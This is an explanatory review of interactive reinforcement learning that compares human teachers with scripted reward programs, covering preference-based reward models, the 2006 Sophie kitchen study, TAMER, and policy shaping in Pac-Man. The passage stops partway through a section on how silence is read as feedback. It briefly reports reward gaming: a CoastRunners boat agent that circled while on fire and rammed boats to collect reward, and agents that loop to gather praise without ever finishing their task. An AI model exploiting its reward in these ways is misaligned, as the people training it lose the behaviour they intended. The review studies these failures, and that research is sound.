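# Human teachers and scripted rewards in interactive reinforcement learning: evidence on the gap

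## Human teachers, scripted teachers and how the gap between them is measured

Interactive reinforcement learning methods train a robot or software agent with feedback from a person who watches it practise. The person might press a button for good or bad, suggest the next move, or choose the better of two short clips, and the agent adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often develop these methods with a computer program in the person's place. The program computes its feedback from a known measure of success and gives it immediately. Several groups have run the same learning method with both kinds of teacher, and their experiments help show how far results obtained with the program hold when people do the teaching.

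### Learning from reward, learning from a teacher

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs no person. At each moment the agent finds itself in some state, which for a simulated walking robot might be the angles and speeds of its joints. It chooses an action, such as how hard to drive each joint. The environment then moves to a new state and supplies a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to a high return, the sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, write the return in its usual discounted form:

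G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes third in the sequence adds 0.81 to the total.

What an agent learns depends on its reward function, the rule that turns states and actions into rewards. A game already has one in its score, but for a household robot or a self-driving car somebody has to write it, and a plausible attempt can go badly wrong. Muslimani and Taylor describe an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, which earned the most reward by driving in circles while on fire and ramming other boats. The argument for having a human teacher is that anyone watching would have quickly objected to this behavior.

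The teacher's feedback can take several forms. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) sorts them partly by which part of the learner they affect. Evaluative feedback marks what the agent just did with a plus, a minus or a number, and commonly serves as extra reward or as the only reward. Advice names an action to take, and either changes the policy directly or steers exploration. A rating scores a single clip of behaviour on a scale. A preference label records which of two clips, or segments, is better. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, also covers demonstrations, corrections and remarks in ordinary language.

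The form of feedback matters because each form poses different difficulties for a person, none of which a program has. A person's evaluative feedback always arrives a little after the action that prompted it, so the learner has to work out which action the person meant. Ratings require the person to apply the same scale throughout. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

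### The scripted teacher

A scripted teacher can give feedback in any of these forms, provided that somebody has already written down the right answer. For preference labels the right answer comes from the task reward, the reward function built into the test environment. The researchers hide it from the agent and let the script consult it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, define the perfect version. Take two segments, σ⁰ and σ¹, each H steps long, and write r for the task reward:

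σ⁰ wins if Σ r(s⁰ₜ, a⁰ₜ) > Σ r(s¹ₜ, a¹ₜ), summing over t = 1 … H; otherwise σ¹ wins.

The script picks the segment with the larger sum of task reward, however small the margin. Christiano and colleagues had used the same rule, with indifference for ties, as their "synthetic oracle". Scripts for other kinds of feedback work similarly. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the script assigns a segment to a rating class by comparing its return with fixed boundaries between the classes. To give a plus or minus signal, a script can compare the robot's action with the one a fully trained policy would take.

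Researchers use scripted teachers mainly because they are faster than people. *SENIOR* (2025), which tests a preference-learning method on six simulated manipulation tasks, gives this reason explicitly. Muslimani and Taylor, for example, ran four algorithms in nine simulated environments, with and without their own addition and with five random seeds each, which makes 360 training runs. In their study with people, a session of 1 to 1.5 hours covered one run of each of two algorithms. At that pace, the 360 runs would take 180 to 270 hours of human labelling, and that pace comes from environments they chose because a few dozen labels are enough to solve them.

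Lee and colleagues add that with a scripted teacher, researchers can grade the agent exactly against the script's reward function. They can't do this with a human teacher because nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head.

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, accept both reasons and want scripted tests in every evaluation, since these allow cheap and consistent comparisons between methods. But they object to relying on scripted tests alone. Unlike a person, a script does not tire, get distracted, misread the task or answer late. It also needs a reward function, whereas learning from people is meant for tasks where nobody has written one. Some researchers therefore program scripted teachers to make mistakes or skip questions, though each of these faults is still a guess about how people behave.

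### From labels to a reward model

Deep reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than any person could grade. Christiano and colleagues got round this by training a reward model, a learned function that predicts the teacher's judgments and then supplies reward at every step. The standard way to connect predicted rewards with labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Let R⁰ and R¹ be the sums of predicted reward over the two segments. Then

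P(σ¹ preferred to σ⁰) = exp(R¹) / (exp(R⁰) + exp(R¹)).

Suppose the model predicts a return of 5 for one clip and 4 for the other. Since exp(5) is about 148.4 and exp(4) is about 54.6, the probability that the teacher prefers the first clip is 148.4 / 203.0, or about 0.73. Only the difference between the returns matters, so returns of 105 and 104 also give 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

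Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters so that it assigns high probability to the labels the teacher chose. The penalty for each label is the negative natural logarithm of that probability (the cross-entropy loss). If the teacher picks the clip with predicted return 5, the penalty is 0.31. If the teacher picks the other clip, the penalty is 1.31, and fitting raises that clip's predicted return relative to the first clip's. For numerical ratings, the usual penalty is the squared difference between the rating and the predicted return. The agent then trains against the updated reward model, the system draws new pairs to label from the resulting behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

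The formula assumes that teachers are inconsistent when two clips have similar returns and become more reliable as the difference grows. A perfect scripted teacher, by contrast, picks the 5 over the 4 every time. Lee and colleagues multiply the returns by a constant β to cover the range from random choice (β = 0) to the perfect script (infinite β). People don't fit the formula exactly either. They make mistakes even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and means that no label is ever more than 95% certain. People also may not judge clips by summed reward at all; *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that they judge by regret, which is roughly how far the behaviour fell short of the best available.

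### Three differences that go by one name

Researchers who report a gap between human and scripted teachers may mean a difference in the labels, in the trained agent's score, or in what the teacher wanted.

Label disagreement is the share of pairs on which a person and the script, shown the same two clips, choose differently. It is easy to measure because no agent needs training, but it means little without knowing how often two people agree with each other. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study of language tasks in which the researchers' judgments matched those of paid workers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. These rates are low, but the researchers agreed among themselves only 60% of the time on a small subset of the tasks.

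The score gap is the difference in result when the same learner gets the same amount of feedback from people and from a scripted teacher. This is the strict sense of the gap, and it matters most to somebody choosing an algorithm. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its learner on seven datasets of simulated robot behaviour, where it averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. The drop came from only two of the datasets, so an average gap may not describe any particular task. With human labels, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one dataset for a two-legged walker and from 66.3 to 59.4 on another. Across the other five, the learner averaged slightly higher with human labels than with scripted ones.

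Human and scripted teachers can also differ in their aims. A person may label carefully and still disagree with the task reward because it does not capture what they like to see. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes five volunteers comparing clips of a simulated robot, with each clip's return displayed above the animation as a tiebreaker for doubtful pairs. In one kind of comparison, most labellers nevertheless chose the clip with the lower return, since behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect to someone watching. This example shows that such disagreement occurs, but not how often. If the displayed return had any effect, it would have pulled people towards the script's answer.

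The three measures can give different results. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) report in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* that agents can score alike even without strong agreement between human and synthetic labels. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated runs of behaviour. They often gave different ratings to runs with similar returns, which a script would not do, but agents trained on human and simulated ratings still performed about equally well. One likely reason is that a reward model loses little by misranking two clips of almost equal value. A high rate of disagreement is therefore weak evidence of a large score gap.

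### The script helps to write the exam

Nearly all score comparisons grade the agent by the task reward. Lee and colleagues, for instance, use a normalised return:

normalised return = (average return of the agent taught by preferences) / (average return of an agent trained directly on the task reward).

The returns of the human-taught and script-taught agents are both sums of task reward, and the scripted teacher also computes its labels from sums of task reward. This measure therefore favors the script when a person's preferences differ from the task reward. Suppose the task reward depends only on forward speed, but a person consistently chooses the steadier gait. An agent that learns exactly what this person wanted will walk steadily but somewhat more slowly, and it will score lower than the script-taught agent. The person will then look like the worse teacher in the results, even though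 the agent learned what they wanted.

Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques from their simulated robot tasks because they thought such a reward represents human preferences poorly. Torques are the turning forces at the joints, which people can't see in a video. Instructions can instead bring people's judgements closer to the scripted reward. Muslimani and Taylor asked people to teach a simulated cart to swing a pole upright, and told them beforehand that a higher pole is better and that rapid spinning is usually worse than barely moving. With that guidance, their method performed about equally well with human and simulated teachers on this task. This suggests that people can apply a stated goal well, but it is weak evidence about tasks where they bring their own goals.

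Because of this bias, a higher score for the human-taught agent is stronger evidence than a lower one. A lower score may mean that people taught poorly or merely that they wanted something different, and the score doesn't show which. A higher score means that human teaching did better even by the script's own measure. Christiano and colleagues found tasks on which human labels beat synthetic ones, apparently because people rewarded useful intermediate steps that the task reward neglected. For the same reason, *SENIOR* is a little misleading when it treats training on the task reward as an upper limit on performance.

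People can also judge the finished behaviour, which is the only way to test for a difference in aims. Christiano and colleagues did this for goals with no task reward, such as a backflip, by stating the goal in words and showing people videos of the attempts. Human judgements are noisy, however, and Metz and colleagues point out that a true reward function may not exist for matters of taste.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

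Even with the right measure, a difference in score is evidence about the teachers only if the rest of the experiment stays the same, including the learner, the behaviour each teacher sees, and the number and timing of the labels.

The learner is easy to hold constant, since the same code and settings can serve both teachers. The agent's behaviour is much harder to hold constant, because in the usual cycle the labels change the agent, and the changed agent produces the next clips. After one round, the human and the script are labelling different clips, and from then on the score reflects the quality of both the labels and the clips. Metcalf and colleagues dealt with this by also analysing the first round separately, when the agents had received no information about any task and both teachers could label the same clips. Training on a fixed dataset, with people and a script labelling the same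 pairs, removes the problem but also removes the interaction.

Giving human and scripted teachers the same number of labels does not quite make them comparable. In that first round, Metcalf and colleagues began with 200 pairs and dropped 27 that the crowd could not judge, which left 173 for both teachers. A script could have labelled the dropped pairs. Each human label was also the majority verdict of 50 participants, yet it counts the same in the training data as one scripted label. A single person teaching a robot at home would have no majority vote to correct their mistakes.

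Timing differences between human and scripted teachers are easy to miss. A script gives labels on schedule, but human contractors may not. Christiano and colleagues attributed one simulated robot's irregular progress to a contractor who departed from the labelling schedule. They also suspected that uneven labelling had hurt some of their Atari results by concentrating labels in narrow parts of the game. Their human-label curves each came from a single run, while the synthetic-label curves were averages of three or five runs, so some of the apparent difference may be due to chance.

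### How often people take part at all

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms with people other than the authors. Their list shows 22 that did and 23 that did not, but one reference appears in both groups, so the split may be off by one. Of the studies with outside participants, nine (41%) included non-experts and none gave adequate demographic detail. Eighteen reported how many people took part, from 4 to 143, with a median of 19. The survey excludes work on language models, purely theoretical papers and unpublished preprints, and its studies came from web searches and citations of two well-known papers, so it gives a fair picture of one research community but not a complete count.

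Robotics research appears to use human teachers more often. Huang, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, examined 18 papers on robots that learn from feedback, 13 from three leading conferences between 2020 and 2022 and 5 added as foundational work. Three used only simulated feedback, five used only people, and ten used both. People therefore gave feedback in 15 of the 18 papers, compared with about half in Muslimani and Taylor's survey, but the surveys differ. One of the three conferences is devoted to human-robot interaction, where a user study is almost required for acceptance, and Muslimani and Taylor did not count authors who labelled for their own algorithm. Eleven of the 18 papers acknowledged that scripts and people give feedback differently, but most of the scripted teachers in the sample were still perfect.

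The 2012–2024 count is still the reference point. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* used it in January 2026 and called the shortage of tests with people alarming.

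## The kitchen-robot study of 2006: what people use a reward button for

The simplest way to let a person teach a reinforcement learner is to let them supply the reward. The algorithm is unchanged and treats the number from the person's button like any other reward. This assumes that people, like a reward function, judge what the agent has just done, don't favour praise over blame, and apply the same rule from start to finish. In 2006 Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* by watching 18 people teach a simulated robot. The study had no scripted teacher for comparison, so it can show where human feedback departs from these assumptions, but it can't measure the gap between human and scripted rewards.

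### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

The robot, Sophie, was a video game character who stood in a kitchen between a shelf, a table and an oven. To bake a cake, Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Sophie could turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down or use it on another object. The task had about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, gave a reward of −1 and restarted the task.

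Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect after action a in state s. Each action moves its estimate part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. The study set the learning rate α to 0.3 and the discount γ to 0.75. If all estimates start at 0, a reward of 1 raises the estimate for the last action to 0.3. Sophie took the action with the highest estimate, choosing at random when the top estimates were nearly tied.

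Participants gave Sophie a reward between −1 and 1 by dragging a vertical bar up towards green or down towards red and letting go. Sophie kept moving while they did this. Participants could also click on an object to show that the reward was about that object. The algorithm handled these rewards like any others, but the researchers recorded the clicks to learn what people meant. They also logged every action, state change, reward, disaster and finished cake, and ended each session with a questionnaire and an interview.

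The participants had no training as teachers. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average, with a wide spread. They taught for as long as they thought necessary, then earned between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone. Only one of them failed to teach the task. A software error interrupted four sessions on the first day, so some of the results cover only the 13 people who finished.

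### Rewards for actions still to come

The instructions described every message as feedback. If people had used every object reward that way, they would always have clicked the object Sophie had just used. But eight people clicked that object for fewer than half of their object rewards.

Thomaz and colleagues then looked for rewards that could only be suggestions about what to do next. All the objects start on the shelf, so an empty bowl or tray there is not an achievement, and praising one while Sophie faces the shelf can only be a suggestion to use it. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such rewards. Many said in the interviews that they had clicked on objects to show Sophie what to use next, while others said they had never understood what the object rewards did.

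Q-learning can't interpret this kind of suggestion. Suppose Sophie has just put down the spoon, and the person praises the bowl to suggest it as the next object. The algorithm credits the praise to putting down the spoon and learns nothing about the bowl. The study may overstate how often people make such suggestions with an ordinary reward button, since the game gave them a tool for pointing at objects. But some rewards given without an object click may also have been meant as guidance, and these couldn't be counted.

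In a second paper with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to accept guidance. Thomaz and colleagues had outlined the design, in which the left mouse button would still send feedback and the right button would point to an object. If the person pointed before Sophie acted, the algorithm would try to choose an action involving that object. In a second user study, Thomaz and Breazeal found significant improvements on several measures of learning. The result supports giving guidance its own channel but doesn't show why this helped. Pointing narrows Sophie's choice of actions, so the agent gets advice as well as a cleaner reward signal, and either could speed up learning.

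### More praise than blame

On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), report that 16 of 18 participants gave more positive reward than negative even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was behaving correctly, so the praise doesn't seem to be just a response to her improvement. They also checked the records of 46 people who had taught agents in their earlier experiments. Forty-five had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the 46 gave mostly praise even though the agents they taught to play Tetris couldn't clear ten lines a game.

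Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. People may be encouraging the robot as they would a child or a pet, and several said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may give up on negative feedback because it seems to do nothing. A Q-learner that receives −1 lowers an estimate but shows no visible reaction. The researchers planned to make the reaction visible by having Sophie undo the last action after negative feedback. The 2006 data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

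### Teachers who change their minds about the learner

Participants gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the ratio rose over the first three quarters of training, approaching or passing 1 for many people. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect that people would get used to teaching and give less feedback over time. In interviews, participants said they had realised at some point that their feedback was helping even though Sophie didn't respond at once. Many described Sophie as learning in sudden jumps. Q-learning looks this way from outside because the agent explores more or less at random and shows what it has learned only when it starts again after a failure.

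Clicks on objects became less frequent over the session. Many people tried them early and stopped after correctly noticing that they had no special effect, although nobody had explained the algorithm. Feedback thus depended on the learner's progress and the teacher's beliefs about the learner, as well as on the action just taken. A fixed reward function doesn't vary with that progress or those beliefs. The rise in feedback also came late, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning benefits more from early rewards. The rise is weak evidence about long training, because anyone who lost interest could stop.

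### How praise can stop an agent from finishing

A bias towards praise can make a return-maximising agent avoid its own goal. Suppose a robot has to walk to a door. The teacher gives 1 for every step towards it and, being kind, nothing for a step away. If the robot steps forward and back for ever, it earns 1 every two steps, or 0.5 a step on average. If it walks straight to the door in ten steps, it earns 1 a step, but then the episode ends and the reward stops. Treating the loop as a steady 0.5 a step, the two returns are:

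circling for ever: 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

finishing in ten steps: 1 + γ + … + γ⁹ = (1 − γ¹⁰) / (1 − γ)

With a discount of 0.99, circling is worth 50 and finishing about 9.6. The learner will choose to circle, although the teacher praised every step in the right direction. The discount decides which course wins:

| Discount γ | Circling for ever at 0.5 a step | Finishing in ten steps at 1 a step |
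|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 9.6 |
| 1 | unlimited | 10 |

In this example, circling becomes the better choice once the discount factor γ passes about 0.933. At 0.99, the final reward would have to be about 45 to make finishing the task the better choice, but the reward bar in Sophie's kitchen only went up to 1. Sophie's discount factor was 0.75, well below the threshold, which may have helped so many participants succeed.

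The task reward for reaching a goal usually avoids the problem. A common choice is −1 for every step until the agent arrives, so going in a loop only lowers the agent's total reward. Tests with a scripted teacher that passes on this reward would therefore never reveal the fault, and a learner could do well in all of them but walk in circles when a person took over the teaching.

Knox and Stone call these loops positive circuits, and they tested for them in two ways. First, they took feedback from 19 people who had taught an agent to drive the mountain car, a simulated car too weak to climb a hill without first rocking back and forth between two slopes. They built a reward model from each person's feedback, then trained new agents on it with 15 different discount factors (γ), for 4,000 attempts each. An attempt ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top. All 19 reward models led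 to the worst possible score with γ at 1, and 18 did with γ at 0.99.

These agents had learned to collect reward very well. With every one of the 19 models, they collected more predicted human reward per attempt at a discount of 1 than at 0, although the car never arrived. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models, and all five went round in loops. But the 19 people had taught a learner that took only immediate reward into account, and they might have taught differently if they had seen the car circling.

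The second test dealt with this objection by letting people teach each kind of learner live. Knox and Stone recruited 42 people online and randomly gave each an agent with a discount of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The agent had to cross a 30-cell grid, which took at least 19 moves, and the session ended after five arrivals or 300 steps. Success fell steadily as the discount rose. Discounts of 0 and 1 differed significantly in how many agents arrived all five times (p = 0.0006), as did discounts of 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03). With only seven to ten people in each group, the test couldn't distinguish 0 from 0.7.

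People adapted somewhat. Two-thirds gave mostly positive reward, compared with nearly everyone in the earlier experiments, and the successful teachers of far-sighted agents used more punishment. One participant in the 0.9 group noticed that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 people produced a reward model with at least one positive circuit, including half of those who had punished more than they praised. To avoid positive circuits, a teacher has to make sure that the rewards around every possible loop add up to zero or less, which is hard for someone pressing two keys.

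### TAMER: predicting the judgment instead of adding it up

Knox and Stone already had a learner that avoids these loops. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) describes this learner, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). It is based on the idea that a person watching the agent has already thought about where an action leads. A press of the plus key is therefore a judgment of both the action and its consequences, so the agent has no reason to add up future judgments.

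TAMER learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback the person would give for action a in state s, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. This is the same as maximising return with a discount of 0. In the door example, the agent compares a predicted 1 for stepping forward with a predicted 0 for stepping back, and goes forward every time, even though the reward stops at the door.

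TAMER also has to account for people's reaction time. In the mountain car task, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. TAMER assumes that a press refers to something between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment equally likely. If the press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. When the person presses nothing, TAMER changes nothing, since they may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

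Nine people taught Tetris agents this way. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game, while the best comparable self-taught learner cleared 5 at that point. On the mountain car task, agents taught by 19 people did better over the first five attempts than a self-taught learner tuned for twenty attempts. After that, the two did about equally well. These results show that human feedback can teach quickly, but they don't measure the gap between human teachers and scripted rewards, because the self-taught agents used different algorithms and had no teacher of any kind.

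A TAMER agent is limited by its teacher's judgment. Ĥ describes which actions the person likes but not what they are for. If somebody blocks the usual path to the door, an agent that knows the goal can plan another route, but a TAMER agent needs new feedback. It also can't easily discover a better method than the one the teacher has in mind. The best self-taught Tetris programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines a game, though they needed thousands of games to learn how. TAMER also requires the teacher to judge an action within moments, which is hard when its effects are hidden or long delayed.

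It doesn't solve the guidance problem either, because a press meant for the next action still trains the prediction for an earlier one. In a 2011 pilot with 16 students, described in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone dealt with this by instructing people not to reward an action before it happened. Unlike Sophie's second mouse button, which adapted the algorithm to people, this approach relies on people changing how they give rewards.

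In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) later restored some foresight by making the task continuing, so that reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start and later rewards still count. In the door example, with a discount of 0.99, finishing repeatedly at 1 a step is worth 100, twice as much as circling. People taught far-sighted agents this way, but those agents updated their estimates for every state equally often, which is impractical in large problems. When Knox and Stone concentrated the updates on states near the agent, the bias towards praise caused problems again, even in continuing tasks.

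## The Pac-Man study of 2015: people taught better than the scripted teacher

The far-sighted agents in the earlier experiments went wrong because they added up the praise they received. A learner can avoid this by treating "good" as a judgment that an action was right, which may be mistaken, instead of as a reward to add up. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) built a method on this idea in *Policy Shaping* and tested it only with scripted teachers. Two years later, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried the method with people. The people taught better than the script, although the researchers had expected them to teach well but not as well as the script.

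### Feedback as evidence about an action

Policy shaping assumes that each of the teacher's judgments is correct with probability C. A teacher with C = 1 never errs, and one with C = 0.5 is guessing. Take one action in one state, and let d be the number of positive judgments it has received minus the number of negative ones. If the action was as likely to be good as bad before anyone judged it, Bayes' rule gives

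P(action is good) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d).

Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7 for every teacher. Two positive judgments and no negative ones make d = 2, and the probability is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. Three positive judgments and one negative give the same probability. A single negative judgment gives 0.3, and an action nobody has judged stays at 0.5.

The agent also learns from the task reward by Q-learning, the algorithm Sophie used. It converts its estimates into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule:

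P_Q(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ), summing over all actions b.

The temperature τ, which was 1.5 in this study, sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher estimates. For each action, the agent multiplies the probability from Q-learning by the one from the feedback, then rescales the products so they add to 1. Suppose Pac-Man can go left or right, and Q-learning gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4. If the teacher has praised right twice and never judged left, the products are 0.30 for left and 0.34 for right, and the probability of going right rises from 0.40 to 0.53.

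Feedback matters most early, while the Q-estimates are still close together. If the agent later estimates that left is worth 10 points more than right, the Boltzmann rule alone favours left by nearly 800 to 1, and two presses of the praise key hardly change that. A mistaken teacher therefore slows this agent down but doesn't usually mislead it permanently. Praise also isn't part of the return, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles to collect it.

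The method needs a reasonable value for C. When Griffith and colleagues used a script that was right 80% of the time and set C to 0.55, the agent learned little faster than one with no teacher. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimates C for each teacher instead of fixing it. A teacher who is always wrong then becomes as useful as one who is always right, because the agent can reverse the judgments. The teachers in the paper's Pac-Man tests were scripts, not people.

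### The same moves, judged by 26 people and a script

Cederborg and colleagues used a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost. The player gained 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating all the food, and lost 1 point for each step and 500 for dying. They recorded themselves playing a series of games, some of which they won, and cut the recordings into five-minute videos.

The teachers were 26 volunteers from the campus community. They played the game for five minutes, practised judging Pac-Man's moves on one video, and then judged a video from each of two other boards. One key meant "correct action" and another "bad action", and Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time to decide. The first instructions didn't cover what pressing neither key would mean.

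To build the scripted teacher, the researchers ran Q-learning until it found a policy that always won. The script then labeled moves in the same videos as good if the winning policy would have made them and bad otherwise. It gave no label to moves that had never come up in training.

New agents then trained for 1,000 games with each set of judgments. Every agent eventually learned to win on these boards, with or without a teacher. The researchers therefore compared average scores across all 1,000 games, because agents that learn sooner have higher averages.

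| Teacher | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Scripted teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, open instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

The script added 18 points on each board, while people with open instructions added 36 on board 2 and 59 on board 3. People and the script were shown the same moves, so people's advantage didn't come from seeing more useful ones. People also did better on task reward, a measure that tends to favour the script. But people and the script may have given different amounts of feedback. People judged about 70% of the moves, and Cederborg and colleagues don't report the script's share.

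The published margins of error are too narrow. The human score for board 2 has a margin of about 1 point, based on 780 learning runs, but those are 30 runs for each of 26 people, and runs that use the same person's judgments share that person's mistakes. Counting each person as a single run, which is overly cautious, widens the margins to about 6 points on board 2 and 22 on board 3. People's leads over the script are still larger, at 18 points on board 2 and 41 on board 3.

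The uncertainty about the script is harder to estimate, because its score comes from 100 learning runs that all used the judgments of one scripted teacher. Another run of Q-learning might have found a different winning policy and produced a better or worse teacher. The study therefore gives good evidence that people on average beat this script, but much weaker evidence about scripts in general.

### A script built on one way to win

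Cederborg and colleagues examined the script's feedback and found that it was clearly bad in a number of states. The script marked down moves that were part of a winning strategy only because its own policy would have won differently. When only one move could save Pac-Man from the ghost, its feedback was correct. The researchers suggest that people taught better because they could approve any move that looked sensible.

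This kind of mistake can teach the agent to avoid a good move without teaching it what to do instead. Suppose two routes to a pellet are equally good and the video shows only one of them. If the script's policy would choose the other, the script marks the recorded move bad, and the formula lowers the probability that this move is good to 0.3. The other route stays at 0.5, but so does every other unjudged move, including a step towards the ghost. In live training the agent would eventually try the script's chosen route and have it marked good, so the recorded videos may have made this script look worse than it would in normal use.

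Policy shaping had also assumed from the start that a teacher knows only one best action in each state, so that praise for one action counts against the rest. When a state in their test games had several best actions, Griffith and colleagues took 10 points off all but one. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, found the assumption too strong. Griffith and colleagues replied that a person would choose one of the good actions far more often than the others. Cederborg and colleagues dropped the assumption from the learner and used the formula above, which judges each action separately, but their scripted teacher still accepted only one action as correct.

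This fault occurs when researchers train one policy and script the teacher to treat any departure from it as an error, which is a common way to script plus and minus signals. A script that compares two clips by their total task reward avoids the fault, because it rates two winning routes equally if they earn the same reward.

### Would a better script have won?

An obvious fix is a script that approves every good action. In *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (2016), Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, including Cederborg, built one and compared it with scripts that knew only one solution. They used simple grid worlds, where they could work out all the best policies in advance. Every script judged about 30% of the agent's moves.

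In one grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, but pits lined one of them. Agents learned fastest from a script that favoured the safe route. Even a script that favoured the route past the pits and marked down the safe one taught faster than a script that approved both. Average reward stayed measurably below the best possible until episode 109 with the risky-route script, and until episode 177 with the script that approved both. Sahni and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because an agent that concentrates on one route has less to learn.

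So punishing good alternatives doesn't always make a teacher worse, and the 2015 explanation can't be a general rule. In a larger grid without pits, the script that approved every good action did slightly better than the rest, and a script that covered only a single path was the slowest. In a larger grid with pits, the earlier ranking reversed when the agent started in a random place each time. The script that approved every good action did better than those that favoured one route, because the agent had to learn what to do everywhere in the grid.

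Pac-Man is probably closer to the random-start case, because the ghost turns at random when it has a choice and can force the agent off any planned route. The 2015 explanation is therefore plausible for Pac-Man, but the grid-world results don't test it in that game. Cruz, Magg and colleagues, in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, also found that the choice of artificial teacher matters, since learners did better with a "polymath" agent as their adviser than with a specialist.

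People may also have helped by steering agents towards the strategies that are easiest to learn. For *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues asked ten graduate students to judge an agent in the grid with pits. Six said they had preferred the safer route, and four had no preference. In a grid with two identical routes, nobody had a preference. So some people give the kind of feedback that worked best in the simulations, even when nobody tells them to. Sahni and colleagues acknowledge that the Pac-Man study can't separate this explanation from the first one.

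Some evidence suggests that people can also teach better than a one-policy script in live training. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had ten volunteers teach agents on a five-by-five Pac-Man board for five runs each. The agents combined feedback with Q-learning in several other ways. When people and the script both gave their advice early in training, the agents taught by people scored higher. This makes it less likely that the 2015 result depended on the recorded videos.

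Yu and colleagues give the same explanation as Cederborg and colleagues, but it fits Yu's experiment less well. Yu's system turned each recommendation into a plus for one move and a minus for all the others, so people couldn't approve two moves at once. They could still recommend different moves when the same situation came up again.

### What silence means

In the 2015 study, people pressed neither key for about 30% of the moves, and the researchers wanted to know how an agent should interpret this silence. They showed the volunteers mirror images of the two videos so that people would judge the same moves again without recognising them. They told 13 people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. These people were to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and "correct" only when they were sure the move was the best one. The researchers told the other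 13 that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better, and that "bad" was for serious mistakes.

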